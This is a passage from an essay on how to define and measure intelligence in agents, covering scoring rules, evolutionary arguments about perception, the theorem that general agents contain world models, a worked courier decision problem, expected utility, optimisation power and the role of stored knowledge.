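One way to score an agent's picture of the world is to compare what it leads the agent to expect with what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the obvious score for an uncertain prediction, the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the sky is blue on 80% of days and grey on the rest. A forecaster who always gives blue 80% and grey 20% scores an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which mistakenly leaves out the grey days.) A forecaster who always claims to be certain of blue averages 0.80, so a machine trained on this score would learn to overstate its confidence.

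Scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome solves this. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

| Forecast (blue/grey) | Average stated probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.80 | Minus infinity |
| 99/1 | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 50/50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The honest forecast now does best, and claiming 99% is worse than admitting complete ignorance.

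Other rules, such as penalising the squared error, also reward honesty. But with the logarithm, the total score is the same whether the observer asks one large question or several small ones. If an agent gives a blue sky a probability of 80%, and dry ground 90% when the sky is blue, it gives the two together 72%. The separate scores add up to the combined score, because ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.72. AI developers train systems to predict by rewarding them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. MacDermott and colleagues used the same logarithm in the example of the mouse and the cheese, but to score an observer's predictions of the mouse.

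Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is roughly one good way to measure prediction, which is true once someone has chosen the questions. If a system predicted every cloud in a webcam's view but missed the fire in the building below, its score would depend on how many of the questions were about clouds. The observer also needs to know the system's probabilities. A language model outputs them, but the observer has to guess a frog's expectations from its behaviour.

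The stock market shows that something can predict well without pursuing an objective. Today's share price is a good guide to tomorrow's because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. Some investors occasionally do better. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from Bank of America, but that was a judgement about one company among thousands. The market as a whole has no objective, although its traders do. For Yudkowsky and Soares, it still does half the work of intelligence by predicting well. Under Russell's definition, an observer would first have to find an objective for the market, which would be as hard as finding one for the rock.

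However, accurate prediction often depends on action. Yudkowsky and Soares note that predicting the physical world may require experiments, and that a physicist partway through building the apparatus may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering, so a system that had to make its own discoveries could not remain a pure predictor for long.

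### Whether success requires accuracy

Scoring accuracy separately from success matters mainly if a system can succeed without perceiving accurately. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that this is possible, and that evolution has made human perception useful at the expense of truth. He compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in quite different places on the disk, and icons that showed their true locations would only get in the way.

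*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, illustrates the idea with imaginary creatures that see only light grey and dark grey. One kind sees light grey where there is a lot of food and dark grey where there is little. The other sees light grey where there is a medium amount and dark grey where there is more or less. The first kind perceives the order of quantities truthfully, and if more food is always better, it outcompetes the second. But if a medium amount is best, the second kind can feed wherever it sees light grey, while the first can't identify a medium amount by colour.

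*Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (Hoffman, Singh and Mark) used simulated evolution to test whether evolution favors accurate perception. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022), which challenges Hoffman's conclusion, explains how such simulations work. Each artificial creature starts with a random rule that assigns percepts to resources. It forages and is scored by the total payoff of the resources it chooses. The best foragers are most likely to become parents, and their offspring inherit a mix of the parents' rules with a few random changes. Over many generations, creatures that perceived payoffs took over, and those that perceived actual quantities effectively died out.

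*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) later proved that a strategy of maximising expected payoff, without trying to estimate the true state of the world, does consistently better than one that estimates it. Estimating the truth could harm an animal that thinks a pool is 90% likely to be safe and settles on "safe" as the truth, because it would drink and sooner or later die. If it instead kept both probabilities in mind and weighed the outcomes, it would stay away. Its picture would then be both more useful and more accurate by the logarithmic score.

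Prakash and colleagues also count how often payoffs follow the structure of the world. With four amounts of food and four possible payoffs, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign payoffs to amounts, and in 35 of them the payoff never falls as the food increases. With ten of each, the proportion is about one in 108,000, and it approaches zero as the numbers grow. They prove similar results for other structures, including the rotations needed to perceive space. The count gives every assignment equal weight, even those in which the payoff jumps wildly between neighbouring amounts, and payoffs in nature may be more orderly than that. Still, many do rise and then fall. Prakash and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which can kill if there is too little or too much of it, although the range they say people can survive, 19.5% to 23.5%, is too narrow, since people live in La Paz on much thinner air.

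The winning creatures do perceive some things accurately. The one that sees light grey wherever the food is best would get a very good logarithmic score on the question "Will I eat well here?" and a bad one only on "How much food is there?" *Objects of consciousness*, another statement of Hoffman's theory, accepts that perceptions carry information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality. An observer who asks questions relevant to the agent's objective will therefore see much less conflict between accuracy and success than Hoffman does.

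In other cases, an error seems to help. A contributor to a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. An animal that judged the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would survive just as well, so the error helps only if the animal would otherwise flee too late. The same error could be fatal when the animal has to jump a ravine.

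The reply from Berke and colleagues depends on this second use. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it would need to see only whether a pool was good or bad, and could perceive fresh water and very salty water as the same. But suppose it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. The frog must now tell fresh water from very salty water. People have far more goals, and may see a stick as firewood one moment and as a weapon the next.

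Perceiving differently for each goal would avoid the problem, but Berke and colleagues argue that perception is too inflexible for that. A stick looks much the same whatever someone wants it for, and two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after people have measured them. As Berke and colleagues added more independent goals to simulations with one fixed way of perceiving, the difference between useful and truthful perception disappeared. In 2012 Hoffman and Singh had seen no principled reason to expect this, though they left the question open until someone built detailed models.

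Simulations cannot show that this holds in general. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, offers a proof. Let *f*(*w*) be the payoff of situation *w* in task *f*. The importance of distinguishing two situations is then

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = the average of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))² over all the agent's tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

Perceiving the two situations as one makes the agent's payoff estimates worse if σ² is above zero, but does no harm if σ² is zero. For the frog, let a good pool be worth 1 and a bad one 0. When it only lays eggs, fresh and very salty water are both worth 0, so σ² = 0. When it spends half its time looking for larvae, σ² = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the best perceptual system distinguishes the two kinds of water.

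Dalla Riva proves that selection favours perception that preserves exactly the distinctions an agent's tasks require, as far as its capacity allows. When there are too few percepts to preserve them all, the best system keeps the distinctions that matter most, which is why a hunting bird may see movement in fine detail but the texture of still objects poorly. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. Such perception is true only relative to the agent's tasks, because the agent may never perceive a difference that doesn't affect any payoff. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success in a wide range of environments, so an agent that meets their definition is very far from Hoffman's single-task case.

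### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about what a capable agent must have learned. A world model is an agent's internal representation of how its environment works and responds to its actions. The paper uses the term narrowly to mean a set of estimates of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

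The agents in the theorem accept instructions such as "reach this state, then that one" or "do either this or that". The depth *n* of a goal is the largest number of steps it requires in sequence. An agent counts as competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about the agent's inner workings or training.

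They recover the world model by giving the agent choices. Imagine a robot and a door that sticks. An experimenter offers it a goal with two alternatives: either start by turning left, and then have the door open on at most *k* of its next 100 pushes, or start by turning right, and then have it open on more than *k* of them. The robot's first turn shows which alternative it is better placed to achieve. When *k* is 10, a competent robot turns right, and when *k* is 95 it turns left. If it switches at about 80, the door opens about 80% of the time, and the experimenter has learned this without pushing the door or looking inside the robot. Repeating the procedure for every state and action yields the whole model, with an error of at most

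√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.8, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06, and for *n* = 1,001 it is at most about 0.02. More competent agents, and agents that can pursue longer goals, must therefore contain more accurate models. They can still be badly wrong about rare events. When P is 0.001, the first of these agents may have an error almost five times as large as the probability itself.

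Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step are an exception, because such agents can act perfectly while their choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

In one experiment, an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals. This breaks the theorem's assumptions, but a fairly accurate model of the environment could still be recovered as long as the agent did well on average.

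The theorem bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from perceiving and acting without any explicit representation. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model. But they show only that the agent's policy contains the information, and they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. Brooks could therefore accept an implicit model of this kind and still build robots without maps.

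The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the environment's rules never change. It also assumes that the agent always observes the environment's true state. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with perfect perception needs accurate knowledge of how its environment responds to its actions, but not that an agent needs accurate perception.

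*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also lets agents choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The result seems too strong, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that wandering at random is then the best policy for the goals in the proof, because the agent has no time limit and will eventually reach every state. Only the first move requires knowledge, and the agent may reach its goal without knowing that it has. If the goals were defined by what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the world.

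How much an agent must know depends on how the observer states its objective. If the objective is for the house to be warm, the agent needs to know what warms houses, but if it is for the thermometer to read 20 degrees, the agent may only need to know that holding a lit match near the thermometer raises the reading. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly holds that a world model need only capture the properties of the environment relevant to its purpose.

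### Whether text counts as perception

Many AI systems receive most of their information as text, which counts as perception under the textbook definition. It is less clear whether a system that perceives only words can represent anything beyond them.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) distinguish embodiment from grounding, which people often combine. Embodiment is a presence in physical space. Grounding is whatever connects symbols consistently to things outside the symbols, as when "hot" goes with high temperatures. They define intelligence by four properties (motivation, prediction, understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience) and argue that all but prediction require grounding. To be motivated, an agent must rank some states above others, and patterns among symbols don't provide a ranking. To learn causes, it must act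 and see what changes. They conclude that intelligence does not require a body, because a digital environment with consistent rules can provide both the ranking and the chance to act and see what changes.

For example, they imagine a language model that can search the internet, write programs and keep files, and must earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes, compare the income from each kind of work and do more of whatever paid best. A human helper would carry out its instructions when a website required a person. The bank balance would connect the model's words to something outside them.

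Ma and Narayanan's case for ungrounded prediction is weaker. They say language models can pass the Turing test, and that this proves the statistics of text are enough to predict language without grounding. This assumes the models have no grounding, which they leave open elsewhere in the paper. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody could learn the meaning of words from text alone. Others reply that text contains information about the world that produced it, and Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models represent places and dates internally in an orderly way. Ma and Narayanan say their conclusion holds whichever side is right. But if text alone can ground meaning, language models don't show that prediction is possible without grounding.

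Ma and Narayanan also discuss the objection that text carries too little information, because people know things from physical experience that they cannot put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg. They answer that digital systems can record sound and images as finely as people can perceive them, and that programs have learned some physical concepts from images alone. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. But they argue that an agent living entirely in a digital environment would not need such intuition. This fits the definition of intelligence as success at an objective, but it allows a highly intelligent digital agent to be incapable of ordinary physical tasks such as cooking.

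Systems that perceive through text can also fail to check available information. Suppose a user wrongly tells a chatbot that a bridge is open, and the chatbot sends the user there. If it had no other source of information, it can still be rational, like the man on the Champs-Élysées. If it could have checked the traffic news and did not, it is more like the pedestrian who stepped into a busy road without looking.

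## Judging whether actions maximise the chance of success

Accurate perception helps an agent achieve its objectives only if the agent acts on it. To judge an action, an observer must work out what each available choice was likely to achieve, given what the agent knew at the time. The observer can do this exactly if the problem is small enough.

### A courier, a bridge and a camera

A courier has to deliver a parcel by noon and can either cross a bridge or take the ring road. The bridge is closed with probability 0.3. The bridge route gets the courier there on time 95% of the time if the bridge is open, but only 10% of the time if it is closed and the courier has to turn back. The ring road succeeds 70% of the time in either case. If the courier knows nothing more, the bridge route's chance of success is

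0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695,

so the ring road is very slightly better.

Now suppose the courier can check a traffic camera before leaving. The camera makes mistakes. It reports "closed" with probability 0.9 when the bridge is closed, and with probability 0.2 when the bridge is open. It therefore reports "closed" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and Bayes' rule gives

P(bridge closed | camera reports "closed") = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

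After that report, the bridge route has only a 39% chance of success, so the courier should take the ring road. After the report "open", the probability that the bridge is closed drops to 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 0.05, and the bridge route has a 91% chance of success. With two reports and two routes, the courier has four possible policies.

| After "closed" | After "open" | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
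| Ring road | Bridge | 82.2% |
| Ring road | Ring road | 70.0% |
| Bridge | Bridge | 69.5% |
| Bridge | Ring road | 57.3% |

A courier who ignores the camera has at most a 70% chance of success, about 12 percentage points below the best achievable. A courier who checks the camera every morning but always takes the bridge does slightly worse, despite having a much better idea of whether the bridge is open.

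The value of the camera's information is the difference between the courier's best chance of success with it and without it, which here is 12 points. A camera that never made mistakes would raise the chance of success to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 87.5%, so its information would be worth 17.5 points. Free information can't have a negative value for a courier who uses it correctly, because the courier could always ignore it, but it can be worthless. If roadworks cut the ring road's chance of success to 30%, the courier should take the bridge even after the report "closed", since the bridge's 39% chance would still be higher. Neither report would then change the route, so the courier would have no reason to look.

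The benefits of gathering information may also take time to appear. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two agents that can earn up to one point per step. One quickly learns to earn 0.9 points every step. The other experiments for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, then earns the full point every step. After 100 steps the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640 and stays ahead from then on. Before calling the experiments a waste, an observer therefore has to decide how many steps the agent has.

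The courier who reads the camera and takes the bridge anyway shows why Chen was not satisfied with defining intelligence as the ability to predict. Chen thinks such definitions explain a great deal and are practical to test, but do not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore adds "gainability", the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Under Russell's definition, which is based only on action, both wasteful couriers chose badly. Chen's definition also distinguishes their faults, since one never got the information and the other failed to use it.

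However, how much an agent can benefit also depends on its circumstances. When roadworks block the ring road, even a sensible courier gains nothing from the camera, and it would be odd to say that the roadworks had made the courier less intelligent. Chen avoids part of this problem by comparing people with AI systems that have similar senses and powers of movement. To avoid the rest, an observer would have to give both agents the same options, or measure how much of the available benefit each one gets.

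### From chance of success to expected utility

So far the parcel has been either on time or late, and the best action was the one most likely to succeed. But the recipient may also care how late it is. Suppose that a late parcel arrives ten minutes after noon if the courier took the ring road, and the next day if the courier took the bridge. Let arriving on time have a utility of 1, arriving the next day 0, and arriving ten minutes late 0.9. After the camera reports "open", the expected utilities are

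bridge: 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.91

ring road: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.97.

An observer can judge an action by its chance of success when every success is equally good and every failure equally bad. Otherwise, the observer needs expected utility. For example, a courier should take the ring road if it has the higher expected utility, even if the parcel is less likely to arrive on time. An observer who counted only punctual deliveries would wrongly criticise that decision.

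Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility like 0.9 an exact meaning. Suppose the recipient can choose between a parcel that will certainly be ten minutes late and one that will arrive on time with probability *p* and the next day otherwise. If the recipient finds the two equally good when *p* is 0.9, the utility of a ten-minute delay is 0.9.

The theorem concerns preferences between gambles of this kind, and it has four conditions:

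- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to one that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise.

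If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. He therefore does not measure intelligence by the average utility an agent obtains, because one agent's score of 50 and another's score of 5 are on unrelated scales and cannot be meaningfully compared.

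The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it calculated expected utilities. It does not show that the agent's beliefs are accurate, because von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used stronger conditions to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but these probabilities can also be badly wrong. A courier who was convinced that the camera usually reported the opposite of the truth could satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still follow the worst policy in the table.

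The theorem also doesn't prove that a sensible agent must meet its conditions. There is a good separate argument for transitivity. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with, but poorer. Independence is more controversial. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices, which people now usually present in dollars. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. The first choice requires

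0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing),

and the second requires the opposite. Either these people are making a mistake, or it can be rational to care about certainty in a way that expected utility leaves out. An observer who uses expected utility as the standard has to say that they are making a mistake.

### Judging the choice by what the agent knew

A good decision can have a bad result. Russell and Norvig's pedestrian on the Champs-Élysées acts sensibly but is killed. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a lack of intelligence could save a player's life. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player receives the note only by answering yes. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times but would soon settle on yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes to the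 thirteenth note. A player too unintelligent to have noticed that answering yes earns money might happen to say no at that point and survive.

Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions we would expect to be most likely to succeed, whether or not they do. In the game, the first twelve rounds alone don't determine what the player should expect, because they fit the rule "yes wins the note" and the rule "yes wins the note, except in round thirteen" equally well. Legg and Hutter prefer the first rule because of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

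The intelligent choice also depends on the stakes. A player who values their own life at $10 million should turn down the thirteenth note if the chance of being shot is greater than one in a million. Since strangers rarely give away money, a cautious player might well think the risk was higher than that and leave. Answering yes is the intelligent choice only if the player has no reason to suspect danger.

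The word "expected" also has two meanings here. Russell and Norvig base the expectation on the agent's own percepts and prior knowledge, so an observer who knows what the intelligent player knew can call its answer rational after a single game. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent's score in an environment is its average total reward according to the environment's true probabilities. Because the questioner is certain to shoot, the intelligent player scores badly in this game, however many times the observer repeats it. The intelligent player comes out ahead only when the observer includes other games, in which simple patterns usually continue. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want a test to reward sound reasoning on average, even if such reasoning sometimes fails.

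Repetition helps when the bad luck varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose an observer compares one delivery by the courier who follows the camera with one made on a different day by the courier who always takes the ring road. About one time in eight, the better courier will be late and the worse one on time. After 100 deliveries each, the chance that the worse courier has more on-time deliveries is only about 2%.

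### Success through wealth and power

Repeating a task does not remove the effect of lasting advantages. A rich courier could hire a helicopter and arrive on time almost every day without thinking about the bridge. Similar problems arise with animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Russell and Norvig judge an agent's rationality relative to the actions open to it, so a helicopter makes its owner more successful but no more rational, like the radar for falling doors in *Intelligent Agents*. But a thermostat can also do the best its few actions allow, so perfect rationality does not imply much intelligence. Measuring an agent's intelligence requires measuring how much it achieves.

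Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes to measure this by how small a target the agent hits. The observer ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

An outcome among the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one among the best millionth scores about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves that fraction. Since the measure depends on the order of the agent's preferences and not on the size of its utilities, an observer can use it to compare agents that want different things.

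Yudkowsky adds that an observer who knows the probabilities and utilities can rate a plan in the same way, by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. With the original objective of arriving on time, following the camera is the best of the courier's four policies, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Always taking the ring road is second best and scores 1 bit, and the worst policy scores 0. An unlucky day does not change these scores, because they depend on expected utility.

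The observer still has to decide what would have happened without the agent's efforts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default probability distribution, which could represent the agent doing nothing or taking some standard action. If the default is a courier who chooses a route by tossing a coin, and the parcel arrives on time about 70% of the time, a punctual delivery counts as only half a bit of optimisation. If the default is to leave the parcel at the depot, with a 1 in 1,024 chance that somebody else will deliver it by noon, the same delivery counts as 10 bits.

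A rare outcome can be easy to achieve. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky to consider writing ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so either one scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce it. Far more sequences encode a pleasant song, so a song scores fewer bits, though writing one seems to take more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for an agent that could only submit random sequences and learn whether each was right. Bits therefore measure how rare a success is, and how difficult it is to achieve depends on how the agent searches.

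Measuring optimization power in bits also fails to distinguish intelligence from wealth. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the work of clever engineers. This explains where the intelligence came from but gives no reason to credit the buyer with it.

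Yudkowsky's own answer was to take resources into account. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates the resulting definition as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Natural selection also hits very small targets in many domains, from beehives to beaver dams, but human engineers do so faster and with much less computation, so this definition counts them as more intelligent, even if evolution has achieved more. The courier with the helicopter likewise gets less credit for each punctual delivery because it spent so much money.

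At first Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense and proposed a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features, as economists might do for a factory. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving", and gave an example of how it could mislead. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion steps of arithmetic and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal, but the second is probably much better designed. In a purely random search, doubling the number of attempts adds only about one bit, so a mind that reached 40 bits that way would reach about 41 with twice the computation.

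However, he did not think Hanson's method solved the problem. Economists use market prices to compare different kinds of inputs and outputs, but somebody has to be intelligent enough to set those prices well. He also wanted to be able to ask how intelligent a whole economy is, and an observer cannot answer that by relying on the economy's own valuations.

Yudkowsky suspected he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which an observer can rank some pairs of agents but not others. If one courier is on time more often than another with the same van, fuel and camera, the first ranks higher. If the first courier is on time more often but also spends more, the observer may be unable to rank them. A partial ordering is a less ambitious goal than a single score, but it doesn't require the observer to set an exchange rate between money, time and computer memory.

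Some resources are difficult to hold equal even in principle. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that real-world power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from clever scheming. Its example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, not from having the best optimising brain on Earth. To judge his intelligence fairly, an observer would have to compare what he achieves with what somebody else would achieve in the same office. But people win office, trust and money partly by acting intelligently, so whether the presidency counts as a resource or an achievement depends on whether the observer starts watching after the election or before the campaign.

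### Agents that do not try

An agent may also be able to succeed but not try. A bright child who finds an intelligence test boring might tick boxes at random and get a very low score. If intelligence means acting to maximise the chance of success, and success means correct answers, the child has shown very little intelligence.

One possible reply is that the observer chose the wrong objective. In a passage that Legg and Hutter quote, Robert Sternberg describes "successful intelligence" as skill in getting whatever one wants from life, which may be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another. If the child wanted to go outside as soon as possible, ticking boxes at random was an excellent plan. But the plan was so easy that the observer can learn almost nothing from its success about how well the child can solve puzzles.

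The observer could instead give the child a reason to try, such as a prize for each correct answer. Legg and Hutter build this into their formal framework, where the environment sends the agent a reward signal and the agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible. They took the idea from experiments on animals, which cannot understand instructions. They point out that an animal in these experiments has to learn what the task is as well as how to do it, so a poor result could mean that it failed at either. The reward must also be something the agent wants, and food, for example, will not motivate an animal that has just eaten.

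Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective, or no desire to act on its environment, might still be intelligent in some abstract sense. They set this possibility aside because such an agent's intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. That seems right for an agent that will never try at anything, but not for the bored child, who may show intelligence that afternoon by winning every card game.

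Yudkowsky suggests first asking how fast an AI could improve its own intelligence if it tried as hard as possible, and treating whether it would want to try as a separate question. Similarly, an observer can define an agent's ability as how well it would do if it tried. Legg and Hutter's informal definition, which uses the phrase "ability to achieve goals", fits this reading better than a definition that requires the agent to actually pursue them. However, the observer can then no longer judge the agent's intelligence from its results alone. If it does well over many trials without any special advantages, it must have the ability, but if it does badly, it may simply not have wanted the reward.

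## Separating intelligence from stored knowledge

A system may also succeed because it already has the answers. A student who finds tomorrow's exam paper and memorises the solutions can get full marks, but nobody would treat those marks as a measure of intelligence. Yet knowledge also helps people solve new problems, so an observer cannot simply ignore it.

### Is a library intelligent?

Henmon's 1921 definition is the most favourable to knowledge: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." In reply, Legg and Hutter ask whether a library or the internet is intelligent if it contains a lot of knowledge. They require that an agent be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose, and they would call information that does not serve a range of purposes "data". They suggest that Henmon's wording may reflect a time before computers could store vast amounts of information.

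The library is a slightly unfair example, because Henmon's definition covers both acquiring knowledge and possessing it. A library possesses knowledge in some sense, but it can't acquire any by itself, since librarians choose and buy the books. Whether a library counts as intelligent also depends on where the observer draws its boundary. The shelves alone receive no percepts and take no actions, so they are not an agent. The shelves and the staff together receive readers' questions and hand out books, which they can do well or badly. A small library whose staff find the right book in five minutes may serve its readers better than a huge one without a catalogue.

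Several of the dictionary definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection also require that knowledge be used. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as the capacity "to acquire and apply knowledge", and the Compact Oxford definition includes skills as well. The goal-based definition treats knowledge as a means to success. An agent may have to know a great deal to do well in some environments, but it doesn't count as more intelligent for having knowledge that never affects what it does.

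### Knowing the same and acting differently

Allen Newell, whose General Problem Solver was an early attempt to model human reasoning, defined intelligence by the use of knowledge in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) explain the idea in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*. Engineers can describe a computer at several levels: electrons in devices, currents in circuits, bits in logic gates or symbols in a program. Newell added a level above these, at which an agent consists only of a body, goals and knowledge. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Nothing limits how much it can know or how much of its knowledge it can apply at once.

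No physical machine fully meets this description, because real machines have limited time and memory. Rosenbloom and colleagues therefore call a system intelligent to the degree that it approximates the ideal. Its intelligence is how well it applies the knowledge it has to the tasks within its scope.

Suppose two kitchen robots have the goal of serving guests nothing that will make them ill. Both have stored the facts that Maria is allergic to peanuts and that satay sauce contains peanuts, and both answer correctly when asked about either fact. When Maria orders satay, the first robot puts the two facts together and offers her something else. The second checks only whether the word "peanut" appears in the name of the dish, and serves it. Both robots have the same stored facts, but by Newell's standard the first is more intelligent. A third robot that had no information about satay sauce would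 serve the dish too, but its intelligence could still be perfect by that standard if it applied everything it did know.

As with rationality, even a thermostat can be perfect by this standard if it always acts on its one piece of information about the room. Rosenbloom and colleagues allow for such cases by treating generality as a separate quality: the range of goals a system can have and the range of knowledge it can acquire and use. Legg and Hutter instead include performance across a wide range of environments in their definition of intelligence, so a thermostat has little intelligence by their definition.

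It can also be hard to say what a system knows. The second robot had both facts but never drew the conclusion that follows from them, that Maria should not eat the satay. If knowing some facts includes knowing everything that follows from them, anyone who has learned the rules of chess already knows enough to play perfectly. Neither beginners nor world champions play perfectly, because nobody can work out all the consequences in time.

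Champions do better partly because they remember what they worked out before. Soar, the program that Rosenbloom and colleagues were developing, does something similar. Its long-term memory consists of rules, each of which retrieves information when its conditions match the current situation. If the retrieved information does not settle what to do next, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse. It then makes resolving the impasse a new goal and stores the result as another rule, whose conditions are the features of the situation that mattered to the result. When the same situation comes up again, Soar retrieves the answer without having to work it out. Someone who saw only this retrieval could not tell that Soar had learned the answer by solving the problem earlier.

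### Knowledge as the main source of competence

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991) that a program becomes highly competent mainly because of specific stored knowledge of this kind, and much less because of its general methods of reasoning. They called this the knowledge principle. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s provided much of the evidence. One of them, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections by linking several hundred if-then rules that its builders had collected from physicians. Its reasoning was simple, but in a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists rated its treatments for meningitis at least as highly as those of physicians at Stanford. By 1991, Lenat had also started Cyc, a project to write down millions of pieces of common sense by hand.

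The knowledge principle is about what causes competence, so it is compatible with the goal-based definition. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Lenat and Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power "to rapidly find an adequate solution" among what looks to observers like an immense number of possibilities. Finding such a solution is a form of success, and knowledge makes the search fast.

However, the principle makes it harder to separate knowledge from the ability to use it. The robot that served the satay would have done better with one more stored rule, "check the ingredients of every dish". Rosenbloom and colleagues count this rule as knowledge too, because their definition of procedural knowledge includes knowing which action to take when. An engineer who kept adding such rules could turn the second robot into the first, and an observer could correctly say either that the robot now uses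 its knowledge better or that it knows more.

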